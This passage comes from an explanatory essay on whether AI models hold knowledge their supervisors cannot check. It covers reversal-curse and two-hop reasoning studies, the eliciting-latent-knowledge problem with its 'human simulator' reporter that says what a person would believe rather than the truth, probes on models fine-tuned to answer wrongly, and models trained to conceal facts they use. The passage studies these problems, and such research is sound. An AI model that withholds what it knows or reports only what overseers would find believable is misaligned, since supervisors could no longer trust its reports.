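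The most demanding successor is *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026), which has 405 questions from physics, chemistry and biology papers published after March 2025. Test-takers read the setup and the planned measurements, not the finished abstract, and more than half of the questions require a number or a free-form answer instead of a choice. The 15 models had no web access and scored between 14% and 26%, while experts in the relevant fields scored about 20%. Some models beat the experts, but by far less than on BrainBench. The newest models tested were from late 2025, so later ones may do better.

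The experts' one clear advantage was a better sense of when they were likely to be right. They were right about 5% of the time on questions they judged impossible to predict without running the experiment, and about 80% of the time on those they judged quite predictable. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% whatever confidence they stated. On BrainBench, where Luo and colleagues calculated confidence from the models' probabilities, models were right more often when they were more confident. The two tests differ in too many ways to say why, but models may hold some information about their own reliability that they don't report when asked to rate it. For a supervisor who cannot check the answers, knowing which ones to trust may matter as much as a few extra points of accuracy.

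### Where the examples run out

These studies support the claim that pretraining can make a model better than individual people, and sometimes better than panels of specialists, at answering familiar kinds of questions. The neuroscientists were poor at predicting results, so the models had no good human forecasts to copy. But the models were trained on thousands of finished studies that reported a method with its outcome, and those outcomes came from experiments rather than human judgment.

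None of this work covers tasks that lack good examples from people, including experts. Zhang and colleagues say that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert could not devise. Abreu and colleagues note that their framework leaves out "skill discovery".

The million-line program from OpenAI's example probably raises both kinds of question. People have reported and fixed an enormous number of bugs in ordinary code, so a pretrained model may well judge a single function better than the person who wrote it. But whether the whole program is safe to run could depend on how thousands of functions interact, in a design unlike anything people have built. A model would learn much less about that from text about other programs.

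## Joining facts that were never written down together

Majority votes and pooled observations combine many reports about the same thing. Some implied answers instead require joining different facts, because half of the answer is in one document and half in another.

### Fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome

In people with Raynaud's syndrome, cold makes the small blood vessels in the fingers and toes clamp shut, and the skin turns pale and numb. By the mid-1980s, researchers had published about 2,000 articles on the condition. Some had found that patients' blood was unusually thick, that their platelets (the blood cells that start clots) clumped too readily, and that their vessels constricted too easily. Other researchers had published about 1,000 articles on dietary fish oil, which seemed to thin the blood, make platelets clump less and make vessels constrict less easily. The two groups seem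 to have worked in isolation.

Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, noticed by chance that the two sets of findings matched. In 1986 he proposed that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's, which nobody had suggested before. He called such connections "undiscovered public knowledge" because anyone could have read both halves in a library. In 1988, doctors at Albany Medical College reported a controlled trial with 32 patients and concluded that fish oil may help them tolerate cold and delay the spasms.

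Swanson connected fish oil to Raynaud's through blood thickness. Raynaud's is associated with thick blood, and fish oil thins blood, so fish oil may relieve Raynaud's. This doesn't prove that it does, because thick blood might be a side effect of the disease, or fish oil might thin it too little to matter. The literature implied that the treatment was worth trying, but finding out whether it worked required a trial.

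Pretraining on all 3,000 articles would expose a model to everything Swanson used, but it is less clear whether the model would also encode the link. Experiments with invented facts have given mixed results.

### Using facts that are not in the prompt

Out-of-context reasoning means using something learned in training when it appears nowhere in the prompt. According to *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025), the idea comes from a 2023 experiment in which researchers fine-tuned a model on descriptions of a fictional chatbot called Pangolin, including the fact that it speaks German. When they addressed the model as Pangolin, it answered in German, although the prompt didn't mention the language.

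The Pangolin documents stated the fact outright. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, 2024) tested a harder case, in which no single document contained the fact. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances between well-known cities and five cities with code names such as "City 50337". One training example gave the distance from City 50337 to Sydney as 16,900 km. One distance narrows a city's location to a circle, but distances to three known cities usually determine it. The researchers used only known cities at least 2,000 km away, so that the model could not just pick a nearby city, and added noise so that the numbers would not match distances memorized in pretraining.

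After the model had seen about five thousand examples per place, the researchers asked it which city each code name stood for. It gave the right answer (Paris, for City 50337) 56% of the time on average, without writing any reasoning and with no distances in the prompt. It could also use what it had inferred. When choosing the typical food of a code-named city from options that included food from neighboring countries, it gave the correct one a probability of 57% on average.

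Four other tasks varied what the model had to infer. In one, it was trained on inputs and outputs of 19 arithmetic functions with meaningless names. It could write correct definitions for most of the simple ones, such as adding 14, but struggled with functions that both multiply and add. In another, it was trained on single flips of biased coins. It takes at least 122 flips to distinguish, with 90% confidence, a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that lands heads 80% of the time, so the model had to combine many examples. Its direct answers were often wrong, but in 22 of 24 cases the researchers could tell from the probabilities it gave which of the two coins GPT-3.5 had been fine-tuned on.

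In a third task, the training data revealed only whether sums of several hidden variables, each 0 or 1, were odd or even. GPT-3.5 gave the correct values an average probability of 80%. It did much worse when each training example came from one of two unnamed functions. It picked out the right pair more often than the baseline, but still performed poorly.

GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that the researchers gave to both. GPT-3.5 did worse when the researchers put up to 200 examples in its prompt instead of fine-tuning it on them. This suggests that the model inferred the city during training, so that its weights represented the implied answer, rather than recalling distances and working out the city when asked.

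*Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) reviews later experiments that found something similar for behavior. A model fine-tuned on examples of insecure code could report that the code it writes is insecure. Another model, fine-tuned to give nineteenth-century names for birds, also acted in other ways as if it were living in the nineteenth century.

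For the city task, the researchers wrote thousands of training examples with clues about each hidden city. The model already knew Paris well, so it only had to learn which familiar city a new label stood for. Treutlein and colleagues note that ordinary pretraining data would scatter the clues among many irrelevant documents, which could make the inference harder, although the greater variety might help.

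### Facts that work in one direction

Reversing a stated fact is about the simplest inference there is. If the composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne, then Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on sentences like this about invented celebrities, with thirty paraphrases of each fact. The training sentences put the description before the name. Given the description, the largest model named the right person 96.7% of the time, but given the name, it produced the right description only 0.1% of the time.

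Models trained on sentences that began with the name also failed when the question began with the description, giving the correct name no more probability than a random one. The researchers tried larger models, more data, and extra facts written in both orders to teach the models that facts are reversible, but none of it helped. But when the original sentence was in the prompt, models reversed it easily.

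The same pattern appears with real people. GPT-4 could name a parent of a famous person 79% of the time, but when Berglund and colleagues gave it the parents it had named and asked for the child, it succeeded 33% of the time. It could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name her son. OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 to avoid questions about private individuals, which could explain some of this gap, but Llama 1 models that had only been pretrained were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

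The training objective is a likely explanation. Training on a sentence that names the composition before Hawthorne strengthens the prediction of "Hawthorne" from the composition. According to *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026), it does not directly reinforce the prediction of the composition from "Hawthorne". *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves that when a simplified model is trained on facts in one direction only, the weights that would store the reverse are zero.

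Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, point out that this problem remains even after training on trillions of words, because most facts are rare and a rare fact may appear in only one order. They found that it helps to train models on each text backwards as well as forwards, keeping names intact. But such remedies may not give the model a more general grasp of a fact. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found that two kinds of training that reduce the problem work only if the model has to predict the missing name during training. Their measurements suggest that the model then stores the two directions as separate entries.

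In *Connecting the Dots*, models trained to compute arithmetic functions only from input to output could also invert them, finding an input from an output. Treutlein and colleagues suspect this worked because the functions were simple and the models had already learned to invert them in pretraining. Pretraining could not have taught a model to link *Abyssal Melodies* to its composer, because the composer was invented.

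### Two lookups in one reply

Swanson's inference needed two facts. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, tested whether models can join two facts they learned from separate documents. They fine-tuned several models, including GPT-4o, on facts about fictional people. One document said that Russ is married to Hay, and another said that Hay was born in a city called Showing. They then asked the models in which city Russ's spouse was born. The training data also included answers to this question for 450 other couples, to teach the models how to answer it.

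The models recalled the individual facts almost perfectly. They usually gave the right city when they could write out their reasoning, but did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately.

One explanation is the order in which a model looks things up. A transformer, the type of network behind almost all large language models, passes its input through its layers from first to last before it produces the next fragment of text. It seems to store each fact mainly in a few neighboring layers. To answer immediately, the model has to find Russ's spouse, Hay, in one layer and then look up Hay's birthplace in a later one. If the birthplace is stored in an earlier layer than the marriage, the model finds Hay's name too late to look up the birthplace.

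However, if facts landed in random layers, the order would be right about half the time, so this problem alone should have left accuracy around 50%. The models still failed when Balesni and colleagues forced the right order by letting only the first layers learn the marriages and only later layers learn the birthplaces.

They suspect the problem is how the model represents Hay. Learning the marriage trains the model to produce "Hay" as an output, while learning the birthplace trains it to respond to "Hay" as an input, and the internal form that works for one may not work for the other. This hypothesis would explain why written reasoning helps so much, because once the model has written "Hay", the name is part of its input and the second lookup is an ordinary question about Hay. It would also explain why the models did better than chance when both facts had appeared in the same training document,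 because they could then link Russ to Showing directly.

Models did better when one of the two facts came from pretraining. Balesni and colleagues taught Llama 3 that an invented person's favorite programming language is Scala, then asked who created that person's favorite language. Over 17 sets of such facts, the model answered about 20% of the questions correctly without written reasoning. It knew about 65% of the real-world facts involved, so it joined the two facts in a little under a third of the cases where it could have. No text could have linked the invented person to Scala's creator, so this is solid evidence that models can sometimes join facts internally. The researchers did not establish why a fact from pretraining helps. Perhaps a name that occurs in many contexts during pretraining has a representation that works as both an output and an input.

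Fine-tuning may also be a poor stand-in for pretraining, so Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. The models learned the individual facts with 97% accuracy but answered only about 1% of questions that combined them, such as when someone's friend was born. For some of the people, the researchers then added sentences that combined facts, for example by giving a friend's birthday without the friend's name. In the best case, the models answered 76% of two-step questions about people who had appeared in such sentences but had been left out of fine-tuning. For people who had never appeared in a combined sentence, accuracy stayed at 1% or 2% in every version of the experiment. The models had apparently learned particular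 combinations rather than a general way to combine facts.

Models often do better on tests that use real facts, but the results are harder to interpret. A model may correctly name the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born just because her name and "United States" occur together in many documents. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues therefore excluded questions whose starting point and answer might have occurred together in training.

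*Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) did not exclude such questions. The researchers gave a Llama 3 model with eight billion weights questions that chain two, three or four real facts. When the model knew every separate fact, it correctly answered 59% of the two-fact questions and 41% of the longer ones. In the four-fact questions, the researchers could often read the final answer from an earlier layer than the first intermediate name, which should not happen if the model works through the chain one step at a time. They found no such inversion in two-fact questions. They think the model recalls many related facts at once and then selects among them.

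Leading models at the time of Balesni's study also did worse without written reasoning on two-fact questions about real-world entities, although the gap seemed to narrow in larger models. None of the controlled tests above used a leading model from 2026, so they cannot show how often such a model would join two facts internally. Leading models now usually write out their reasoning before answering, which removes the obstacle when a question makes clear which facts to look up. A question about Russ's spouse makes this clear, but a question about what might help people with Raynaud's syndrome does not, because it doesn't mention thick blood.

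### Programs that look for the missing link

Swanson later proposed other links in the same way, including one between magnesium deficiency and migraine. Literature-based discovery, the field that grew out of his work, tries to automate the search. If some papers connect A with B and others connect B with C, but none connects A with C, a program lists A and C as a candidate pair.

In *A graph-based recovery and decomposition of Swanson's hypothesis using semantic predications* (2013), Cameron, Bodenreider and colleagues semi-automatically recovered the associations that Swanson had found by hand, using statements extracted from medical papers and structured background knowledge. But they already knew which connection they were looking for, and the difficult part of a real search is deciding which candidates deserve attention. Ten thousand medical topics form about fifty million pairs, and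 a broad intermediate such as inflammation would connect a great many of them.

In early 2020, researchers at BenevolentAI searched a large graph of medical facts, many of them extracted from papers by software, for existing drugs that might treat COVID-19. They picked baricitinib, an arthritis drug that binds to an enzyme that helps regulate how cells take in material from outside. The coronavirus was thought to enter cells by that route. Large trials later found that baricitinib reduced deaths among hospital patients. Much of the benefit may come from the drug's known effect on inflammation, so the search may have led to a good drug partly for the wrong reason.

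Newer systems built on language models, such as Google's AI co-scientist, also propose hypotheses from published research. Like the older programs, they search the literature as they run, so their proposals are not good evidence of what a model learns from pretraining alone.

### What helps prediction gets learned

Inferring the unstated fact would have helped a model predict its training data for the code-named cities, but not for the invented couples. Knowing that City 50337 is Paris made thousands of distances easier to predict, so training pushed the model towards that conclusion. No training sentence mentioned Russ together with Showing, so knowing where Russ's spouse was born made none of them easier to predict. Likewise, no training sentence required a model to predict *Abyssal Melodies* from Hawthorne's name. This suggests that a pretrained model tends to represent an implied answer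 if having it would have improved predictions during training. That does not explain every result, since some models named the creator of an invented person's favorite language, a connection no training sentence rewarded.

The link between fish oil and Raynaud's is more like the case of the invented couple. Before 1986, almost nobody had written about fish oil and Raynaud's together, so making the connection would hardly have helped a model predict the literature. Pretraining alone therefore probably would not have stored the link, even though the literature implied it.

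A model that can write out its reasoning might still connect fish oil to Raynaud's. It would have to recall what is unusual about the blood of Raynaud's patients and then list the things that thin blood. The second step reverses the usual order of a paper on fish oil, which goes from fish oil to its effects. But with a thousand articles on the subject, some probably state the fact in reverse too. The model might never recall a finding that only one obscure paper reports.

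A weak supervisor's labels alone would therefore be unlikely to elicit such a link from the model. A better approach is to have the model write out the steps that connect the facts and have the supervisor look up each one. A medical librarian who could never have thought of fish oil could still check whether any paper reports thick blood in Raynaud's patients.

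## When a model knows something it does not report

Even if pretraining has left the right answer in a model's weights, the model may not give it when asked. The medical librarian could check the fish oil link because the model wrote out its steps and people had published each one. When the model's conclusion stays in its activations, a supervisor has no written steps to check and no published work to check them against.

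### What Alice says and what she thinks

Suppose a developer trains a model to predict what Alice will say next. The developer can check each prediction by waiting for Alice to speak. A model that predicts her words well probably represents some of what she is thinking, such as that she is bored or privately disagrees with her boss. But nobody has trained it to describe those thoughts, and nobody can check its descriptions against her actual thoughts and correct them.

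In 2020, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano used this case to explain what he called inaccessible information. He defined information as accessible if people can check it using other accessible information, or if the simplest model that produces something checkable also produces it. All other information is inaccessible. For example, what a bank statement will say is accessible, but how much money the customer really has may not be.

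The model of Alice lacks only a last step that turns its representation into words. The developer could try to train that step by rewarding descriptions that sound plausible and never contradict anything people can check. But a policy of predicting which answer the developer will find most believable, and giving that answer, earns the same reward. A model that is good at predicting people already has most of what this policy needs, so the policy may be easier to learn than honest description. On the other side, Christiano also noted that working out the truth and then working out what to say takes more computation than simply stating the truth.

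He thought that people who ignore inaccessible information would lose out to AI systems that use it. A company that judged itself only by quick experiments on measurable outcomes would let its code decay and use up its customers' goodwill, because those losses would not show up in the measurements.

One reader objected that there may be no single fact about what Alice is thinking, so no description of it could be the right one. The objection seems fair for some thoughts, but much less so for facts like a bank balance or whether someone has broken into a computer.

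Alex Flint's *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* describes a civilization that has invented machine learning but not Newtonian mechanics. Its astronomers record the planets' positions for a few hundred days and train a neural network that accurately predicts positions many days ahead. They still don't know why the planets move as they do. The network might encode something like the law of gravity, or only well-fitted curves, like the circles moving on other circles that ancient astronomers used to predict the planets fairly well. Flint's astronomers also have no words for gravitational force or mass, so they would not know what to ask the network.

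### The diamond in the SmartVault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, framed this difficulty as a training problem. Their example is the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond with sensors and machinery operated by an AI system. A model called the predictor takes the camera footage so far and a possible plan, and predicts what the camera will show if the system carries out the plan. The system then searches for plans whose predicted footage looks good to people.

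Many of these plans are too complicated for anyone to follow, so people can judge them only by the footage. A plan that swaps the diamond for a fake, or makes the camera play a recording, would look as good as one that keeps the diamond safe. More cameras would help, but a capable enough search might find plans that get around those too.

Christiano and colleagues therefore add a second output, the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People train the reporter on scenes simple enough that they are sure of the answer, and hope that it will also answer correctly about scenes they can't follow.

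To see how this could fail, they assume that both the predictor and the person reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the second depends on the first. Given the values of some variables, the net yields probabilities for the rest. The predictor's net might have a variable for what is at each point in space. The person's might have one variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's bag".

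Two kinds of reporter would then do well in training:

- The direct translator looks up the relevant variables in the predictor's net and converts them into the person's terms. To locate the diamond, it goes through the points in space until it finds the diamond, then reports which of the person's categories that point falls into.
- The human simulator takes only the plan and the predicted footage, works out what a person would conclude from them, and reports that.

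Their answers differ only when the footage would mislead a person:

| What happens | What the camera shows | What a person would say about the diamond | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Diamond | Still there | Still there | Still there |
| A thief takes it in plain view | Empty pedestal | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| A thief hacks the camera, then takes it | Diamond | Still there | Gone | Still there |

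People can confidently label scenes like those in the top two rows, and both reporters match every such label. They therefore have the same loss (the error that training reduces) on these scenes, and the labels cannot make training favor the translator. If people also label some scenes like the one in the bottom row, training will favor the simulator. For example, if camera tricks fooled the labeler in ten of a thousand labeled scenes, the simulator would match all thousand labels and the translator only 990.

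### Attempts to favor the translator

Christiano and colleagues looked for a better method by playing a game in which one player proposes a training strategy and the other describes a possible case where it fails. In one strategy, a person secretly operates the vault, tries to fool other people, and then labels the scene truthfully. A reporter that copies the fooled observers would get these labels wrong. But a reporter that simulates an unusually careful person, who checks for every trick that people know, would match all the labels and still miss any trick that relied on physics nobody understands.

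They also tried penalizing complexity. A simulator has to contain a whole model of how a person reasons, while a translator needs only a kind of dictionary, so the penalty might favor the translator. But if the predictor's net is big enough, the dictionary could be more complicated than the model of the person. They were more hopeful about penalizing computation, because a translator can reuse work the predictor has already done, but they left open whether it would work.

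The Alignment Research Center ran a contest for solutions in early 2022, and its *ELK prize results* reports that it received 197 proposals and gave prizes to 32 that survived the counterexamples listed so far. In one winning idea, a thief puts a screen showing a film of the untouched room in front of the camera, and does so faster on each attempt. Once the screen goes up between two frames of the video, the simulator's answer jumps from "gone" to "still there", although almost nothing about the theft has changed. A penalty on sudden jumps would expose the simulator. But a predictor might store its picture of the world as sentences, where inserting the word "not" barely changes the text but greatly changes its meaning. The translator's answers would then jump too, so the penalty would apply to it as well.

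These counterexamples show that no known strategy is guaranteed to work. They only have to be possible, so they don't show how often ordinary training would produce a simulator.

### Concepts with no human counterpart

The translator needs to match the predictor's variables to human concepts. Christiano and colleagues call the problem of finding this match ontology identification, where an ontology is the set of things someone uses to describe the world. The problem is easiest to picture when a person thinks in terms of solid objects and the predictor represents the world as atoms. A diamond is then a particular arrangement of atoms, so the translation is long but well defined.

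Other mismatches would be harder. A model might forecast elections from patterns in how ideas spread, without representing any individual voter's beliefs. Christiano and colleagues worried most about messy internal computations that people would not recognize as concepts. They were unsure whether ontology identification made up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty.

A translation can also be correct and leave out what matters. In 1763, people used the word "jade" for two minerals that chemists had not yet distinguished. If a plan turned the jade in a vault from one mineral into the other, a reporter using the language of the time would be correct in reporting that the jade was still there.

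### Must the predictor know about the tampering?

The proposal assumes that the predictor "knows" about the hacked camera. Christiano and colleagues argue that it could not otherwise have predicted what the camera would show after the hack. Suppose the thief's recording is from yesterday, when a moth sat on the wall. A predictor that correctly forecasts a moth in tomorrow's footage probably represents that the camera will be showing a recording of yesterday's room. The argument is strong in this case because the forecast depends on the tampering.

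The case for latent knowledge is much weaker for facts that leave no trace on camera. Once the recording is playing, the footage looks the same whether the thief takes the diamond to Rome or loses his nerve and leaves it on the pedestal. Training on camera footage therefore doesn't reward the predictor for working out which happened, and a translator can only translate what the predictor has encoded. A supervisor could still reject the plan after asking whether the camera shows the real room. In Flint's example, a planet's path around the Sun hardly depends on its own mass, so training would do little to make the astronomers' network encode planetary masses, however good its forecasts.

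A predictor could also forecast familiar footage without representing what caused it. If a thousand similar plans have all ended with footage of the diamond, more such footage is a safe guess. Such a predictor would probably fail on new kinds of tampering, so a model that predicts well in unfamiliar situations is more likely to represent the cause.

Burns and colleagues claim that a model able to write complicated code should also know whether the code does what the user asked. If developers reward the model for passing tests, it has to represent whatever the tests depend on. But it may never have needed to represent a security hole that no test touches, although pretraining on discussions of such holes might have taught it to notice one.

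### Science or interpretability

One critic restated the problem in formal logic and argued that it reduces to either automating science or automating interpretability, which is the study of what a network's internal parts compute.

A reporter is like a dictionary that assigns a part of the predictor to each English word. If people's labels are the only feedback, training will favor any dictionary that makes the labeled sentences true. If an egg sits beside the diamond in every training scene, and thieves always take both, a dictionary that assigns "diamond" to the predictor's representation of the egg would pass every test. A reporter could therefore translate faithfully by its own dictionary and still give wrong answers.

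Developers could rule out bad dictionaries by supplying true labels for scenes that people can't yet judge. That would require learning for themselves what the predictor has learned about the world, which amounts to automating science. Or they could supply labels about the predictor itself, by having experts work out which of its internal parts represent the diamond and training the reporter to do the same. The critic prefers this option and suggests starting while the predictor is still simple and following each concept as it develops. The critic concedes that interpretability is far from ready for this and that the reporter would copy the experts' mistakes. The reporter's answers would also reflect what the predictor represents as true, whether or not it is.

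Christiano and colleagues had already considered using AI to speed up science, and concluded that doing enough science to match a predictor's knowledge might take far more computation than training the predictor did. Training might also tend to find the translator anyway, because reading off an existing representation is often simpler than modeling a person. The critic's argument does not rule this out, and if it happened, neither field would need automating.

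### Probing models trained to give wrong answers

Researchers can use questions whose answers they know to test how readily a simple reporter finds the truth. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make mistakes that followed simple rules when "Bob" appeared. In addition problems, for example, Bob accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high, as in 45 + 32 = 87. The team made 96 such models by fine-tuning eight base models on each of 12 datasets.

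They then trained linear probes, which are weighted sums of the models' activations, with weights chosen to separate true statements from false ones. The probes were trained only on Alice's questions, where a statement is true exactly when the model will call it true. On Bob's questions, the truth and the model's answer differ, as the translator's and simulator's answers do when a thief hacks the camera.

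Most probes tracked the truth. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between truthful and untruthful contexts. In a harder test, the team trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. They scored each probe by how often it ranked a true statement above a false one, where 0.5 is guessing. Probes trained on Bob's own answers averaged 0.53, and probes trained on correct answers for Alice's hard questions averaged 0.87. The best method reached 0.79, about 75% of the way from 0.53 to 0.87. It recovered more than 90% of the gap when judging whether a review was positive, but only 40% on science questions.

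Probes on the activations of middle layers mostly tracked the truth, but probes on later layers sometimes tracked what the model was about to say. Two methods that learn almost without labels did worse. Even without any examples of Bob's answers, the researchers could often tell when a model was answering as Bob, because the probes' outputs across the layers formed an unusual pattern.

This is good evidence that a model can represent a correct answer while giving a wrong one. But Mallen and colleagues had fine-tuned the same models to answer correctly as Alice, which directly rewarded representing the truth. A linear probe is also less likely to become a human simulator, because it is too simple to model a person's reasoning from scratch. It could still become one if the model already represented what people would believe, as a model trained on human text may well do.

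Researchers later trained models to keep secrets. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give hints about a word without ever stating it. They recovered the word both by questioning the model and reading its activations. In a follow-up, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), the same group trained models to use a fact while denying that they knew it. One model tailored its replies to a female user but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. The most effective method was to write the opening words of the model's reply and let it finish the sentence. This result is encouraging for catching concealment, but the secrets were facts that people already had words for, and a model that can finish such a sentence has already learned the last step that the model of Alice lacked.

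### Facts a model recognizes but doesn't produce

Models can also fail to report facts that nobody trained them to hide. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measured how much by comparing a correct answer with each plausible wrong one:

K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) ÷ (all pairs of a correct and a wrong answer)

The score can come from the model's observable behavior, such as the probability it gives to each answer, or from a linear probe on its activations. If the probe gives a higher K than every observable score, the model has what the researchers call hidden knowledge. In one example, they asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and one of the models gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%. Ranking by probability put the right answer ahead in three of the eight pairs of candidate answers,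 while the probe put it ahead in all eight.

They tested three models with seven to nine billion weights on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. The probe's K was on average 40% higher, in relative terms, than that of the best observable score. The gap was 57% for Google's Gemma model but only 14% for Meta's Llama. Asking the models whether a proposed answer was true worked better than measuring how likely they were to produce it, so part of the gap is between recognizing an answer and producing it.

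The researchers sampled 1,000 replies to each question, and for 56% of the questions every reply was wrong. When they added the correct answer to the replies for those questions, the probe ranked it above every wrong one in 9% of all questions.

This limits how useful the hidden knowledge is to a supervisor. Using the probe to choose among the model's own replies raised accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%. Adding the correct answer whenever it was missing raised accuracy to 32.0%, but this required an answer key. For a question beyond human ability, someone or something would have to propose the right answer before a probe could select it. The tests used small models and questions about recorded facts, so the size of the gap could be quite different in a leading model.

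### Words a model is ready to say

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, described a readout that needs no labels about what is true. It estimates which words a model's current activations make it more likely to say, either now or later. If h is the list of activations at some layer and h_final is the list at the last layer, at the same point in the text or a later one, the researchers calculate

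J = average of (∂h_final ÷ ∂h)

over many positions in a thousand texts. J describes how a small change in h tends to affect the last layer. Multiplying the model's current activations by J and then applying its usual last step, which turns activations into words, gives a ranked list of words. Averaging over many texts separates what the model is generally ready to say from what it happens to be saying in one of them. The researchers call this method the Jacobian lens, and the part of the model's activity that it picks out the J-space.

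A readout of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 contained assessments that the model had not stated but that a supervisor would want to know about. It included signs that the model had detected a bug in code it was reading and had identified suspicious search results as an attempt to plant instructions.

Much of what the model uses lies outside the J-space. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic invited, write that the J-space accounts for less than 10% of the variation in activity in any layer. Models count the characters in a line to predict where it will end, but this count enters the J-space only when a task calls for it. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while the model was reading a Spanish passage, the model said that the passage was in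 French but went on writing in Spanish. So a model's reports and its predictions can rely on different information. The commentary also cites earlier work in which a model's account of how it had added two numbers had little to do with how it had added them.

One of the commentators, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, reproduced some of the findings on a model with public weights. Gurnee and colleagues call the lens approximate and incomplete. In its basic form, it covers only concepts that match single items in the model's vocabulary, which are mostly short words and pieces of words. The word "bug" in the readout is evidence that the model judged the code to have a bug, but that judgment may be wrong, and the model might equally be representing what a reader would think of the code.

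In another test, the model identified a protein's biological function from its raw sequence, which few people could do by eye. Biologists have names for such functions, so there was a word the lens could show. If Flint's astronomers used the lens on a network that had learned the law of gravity, it could show them only words they already had.

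## Answers that known rules fix but that must be computed

Most unanswered questions in chess and mathematics have computable answers. So do many in programming, where the definition of the language determines what a program does with a given input. A model can do the computation during training or while working on a question.

### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

AlphaZero's network started from random weights, so everything it came to encode about chess came from computation. Given a position, the network outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. A search uses these outputs to look ahead, and it usually finds a better move than the network would choose alone. Training then adjusts the network to better predict the search's moves and the results of the games. After millions of games, the network had encoded judgments that once required a search and could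 make them in a single pass.

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) asked whether any of these judgments were new to people and whether people could learn them. They started from positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, preferred different moves, because the difference was probably something AlphaZero had learned late. For each position, they compared the search's preferred line of play with lines it had considered and rejected. They then looked for a concept vector, a list of weights, most of them zero, that made the weighted sum of the network's activations higher along the preferred line than along the rejected ones (or lower, if the plan was to prevent something).

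Many of the vectors applied to only one position or matched ideas people already had, so the researchers filtered them. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same moves as the finished one. They trained it on the finished version's moves in positions that exemplified a concept, then tested it on other such positions. This eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They then dropped 27.1% of the remainder because AlphaZero's games did not account for those vectors consistently better than games between strong human players did.

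Four grandmasters took part in the human study, three of them rated between 2700 and 2800. Each tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for the same puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer was correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. Converted from percentages to puzzles, the results were:

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
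|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

Together, the four grandmasters went from 13 of 52 to 24 of 52. Each of them improved, but the sample was small and no comparison group studied unrelated AlphaZero positions. Some of the gain may come from getting used to AlphaZero's style, or from learning to distrust the natural move. The researchers did make this comparison with the networks they taught, which learned much more from positions chosen for a concept than from random ones.

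In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to its natural square, e3. AlphaZero first put the bishop on g5, which invites Black to attack it with a pawn, then retreated to e3. The bishop takes two moves to reach e3, but the pawn's advance weakens the shelter of Black's king, and in one continuation this lets White give up the queen for two lesser pieces and still come out ahead. The grandmaster found AlphaZero's plan in none of this concept's four puzzles before the lesson and in two of four afterwards. The lesson on another concept, which involved playing for space while a pawn down, did not work. A grandmaster who had found AlphaZero's move in one of its puzzles before the lesson missed AlphaZero's move in a similar puzzle afterwards.

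Provoking a pawn and sacrificing a queen are both old ideas. Schut and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero differs from people mainly in which considerations it treats as relevant in a given position. Human players learn early to bring the king to safety and control the center, whereas AlphaZero learned no such rules of thumb. Its knowledge was probably easier to pass on because grandmasters already had words for space, pawn weaknesses and king safety. The researchers had also kept only concepts that another network could learn from examples, so the study gives little evidence of how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could not learn.

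### Reinforcement learning after pretraining

A pretrained language model begins reinforcement learning with far more knowledge than AlphaZero had. If the training makes it better at mathematics, it may have gained new ability, or it may only be using what it learned in pretraining more reliably.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base*, tested this on models trained with verifiable rewards, where a response earns 1 if its final answer matches the known solution or its code passes the tests, and 0 otherwise. They measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. The usual test score is pass@1.

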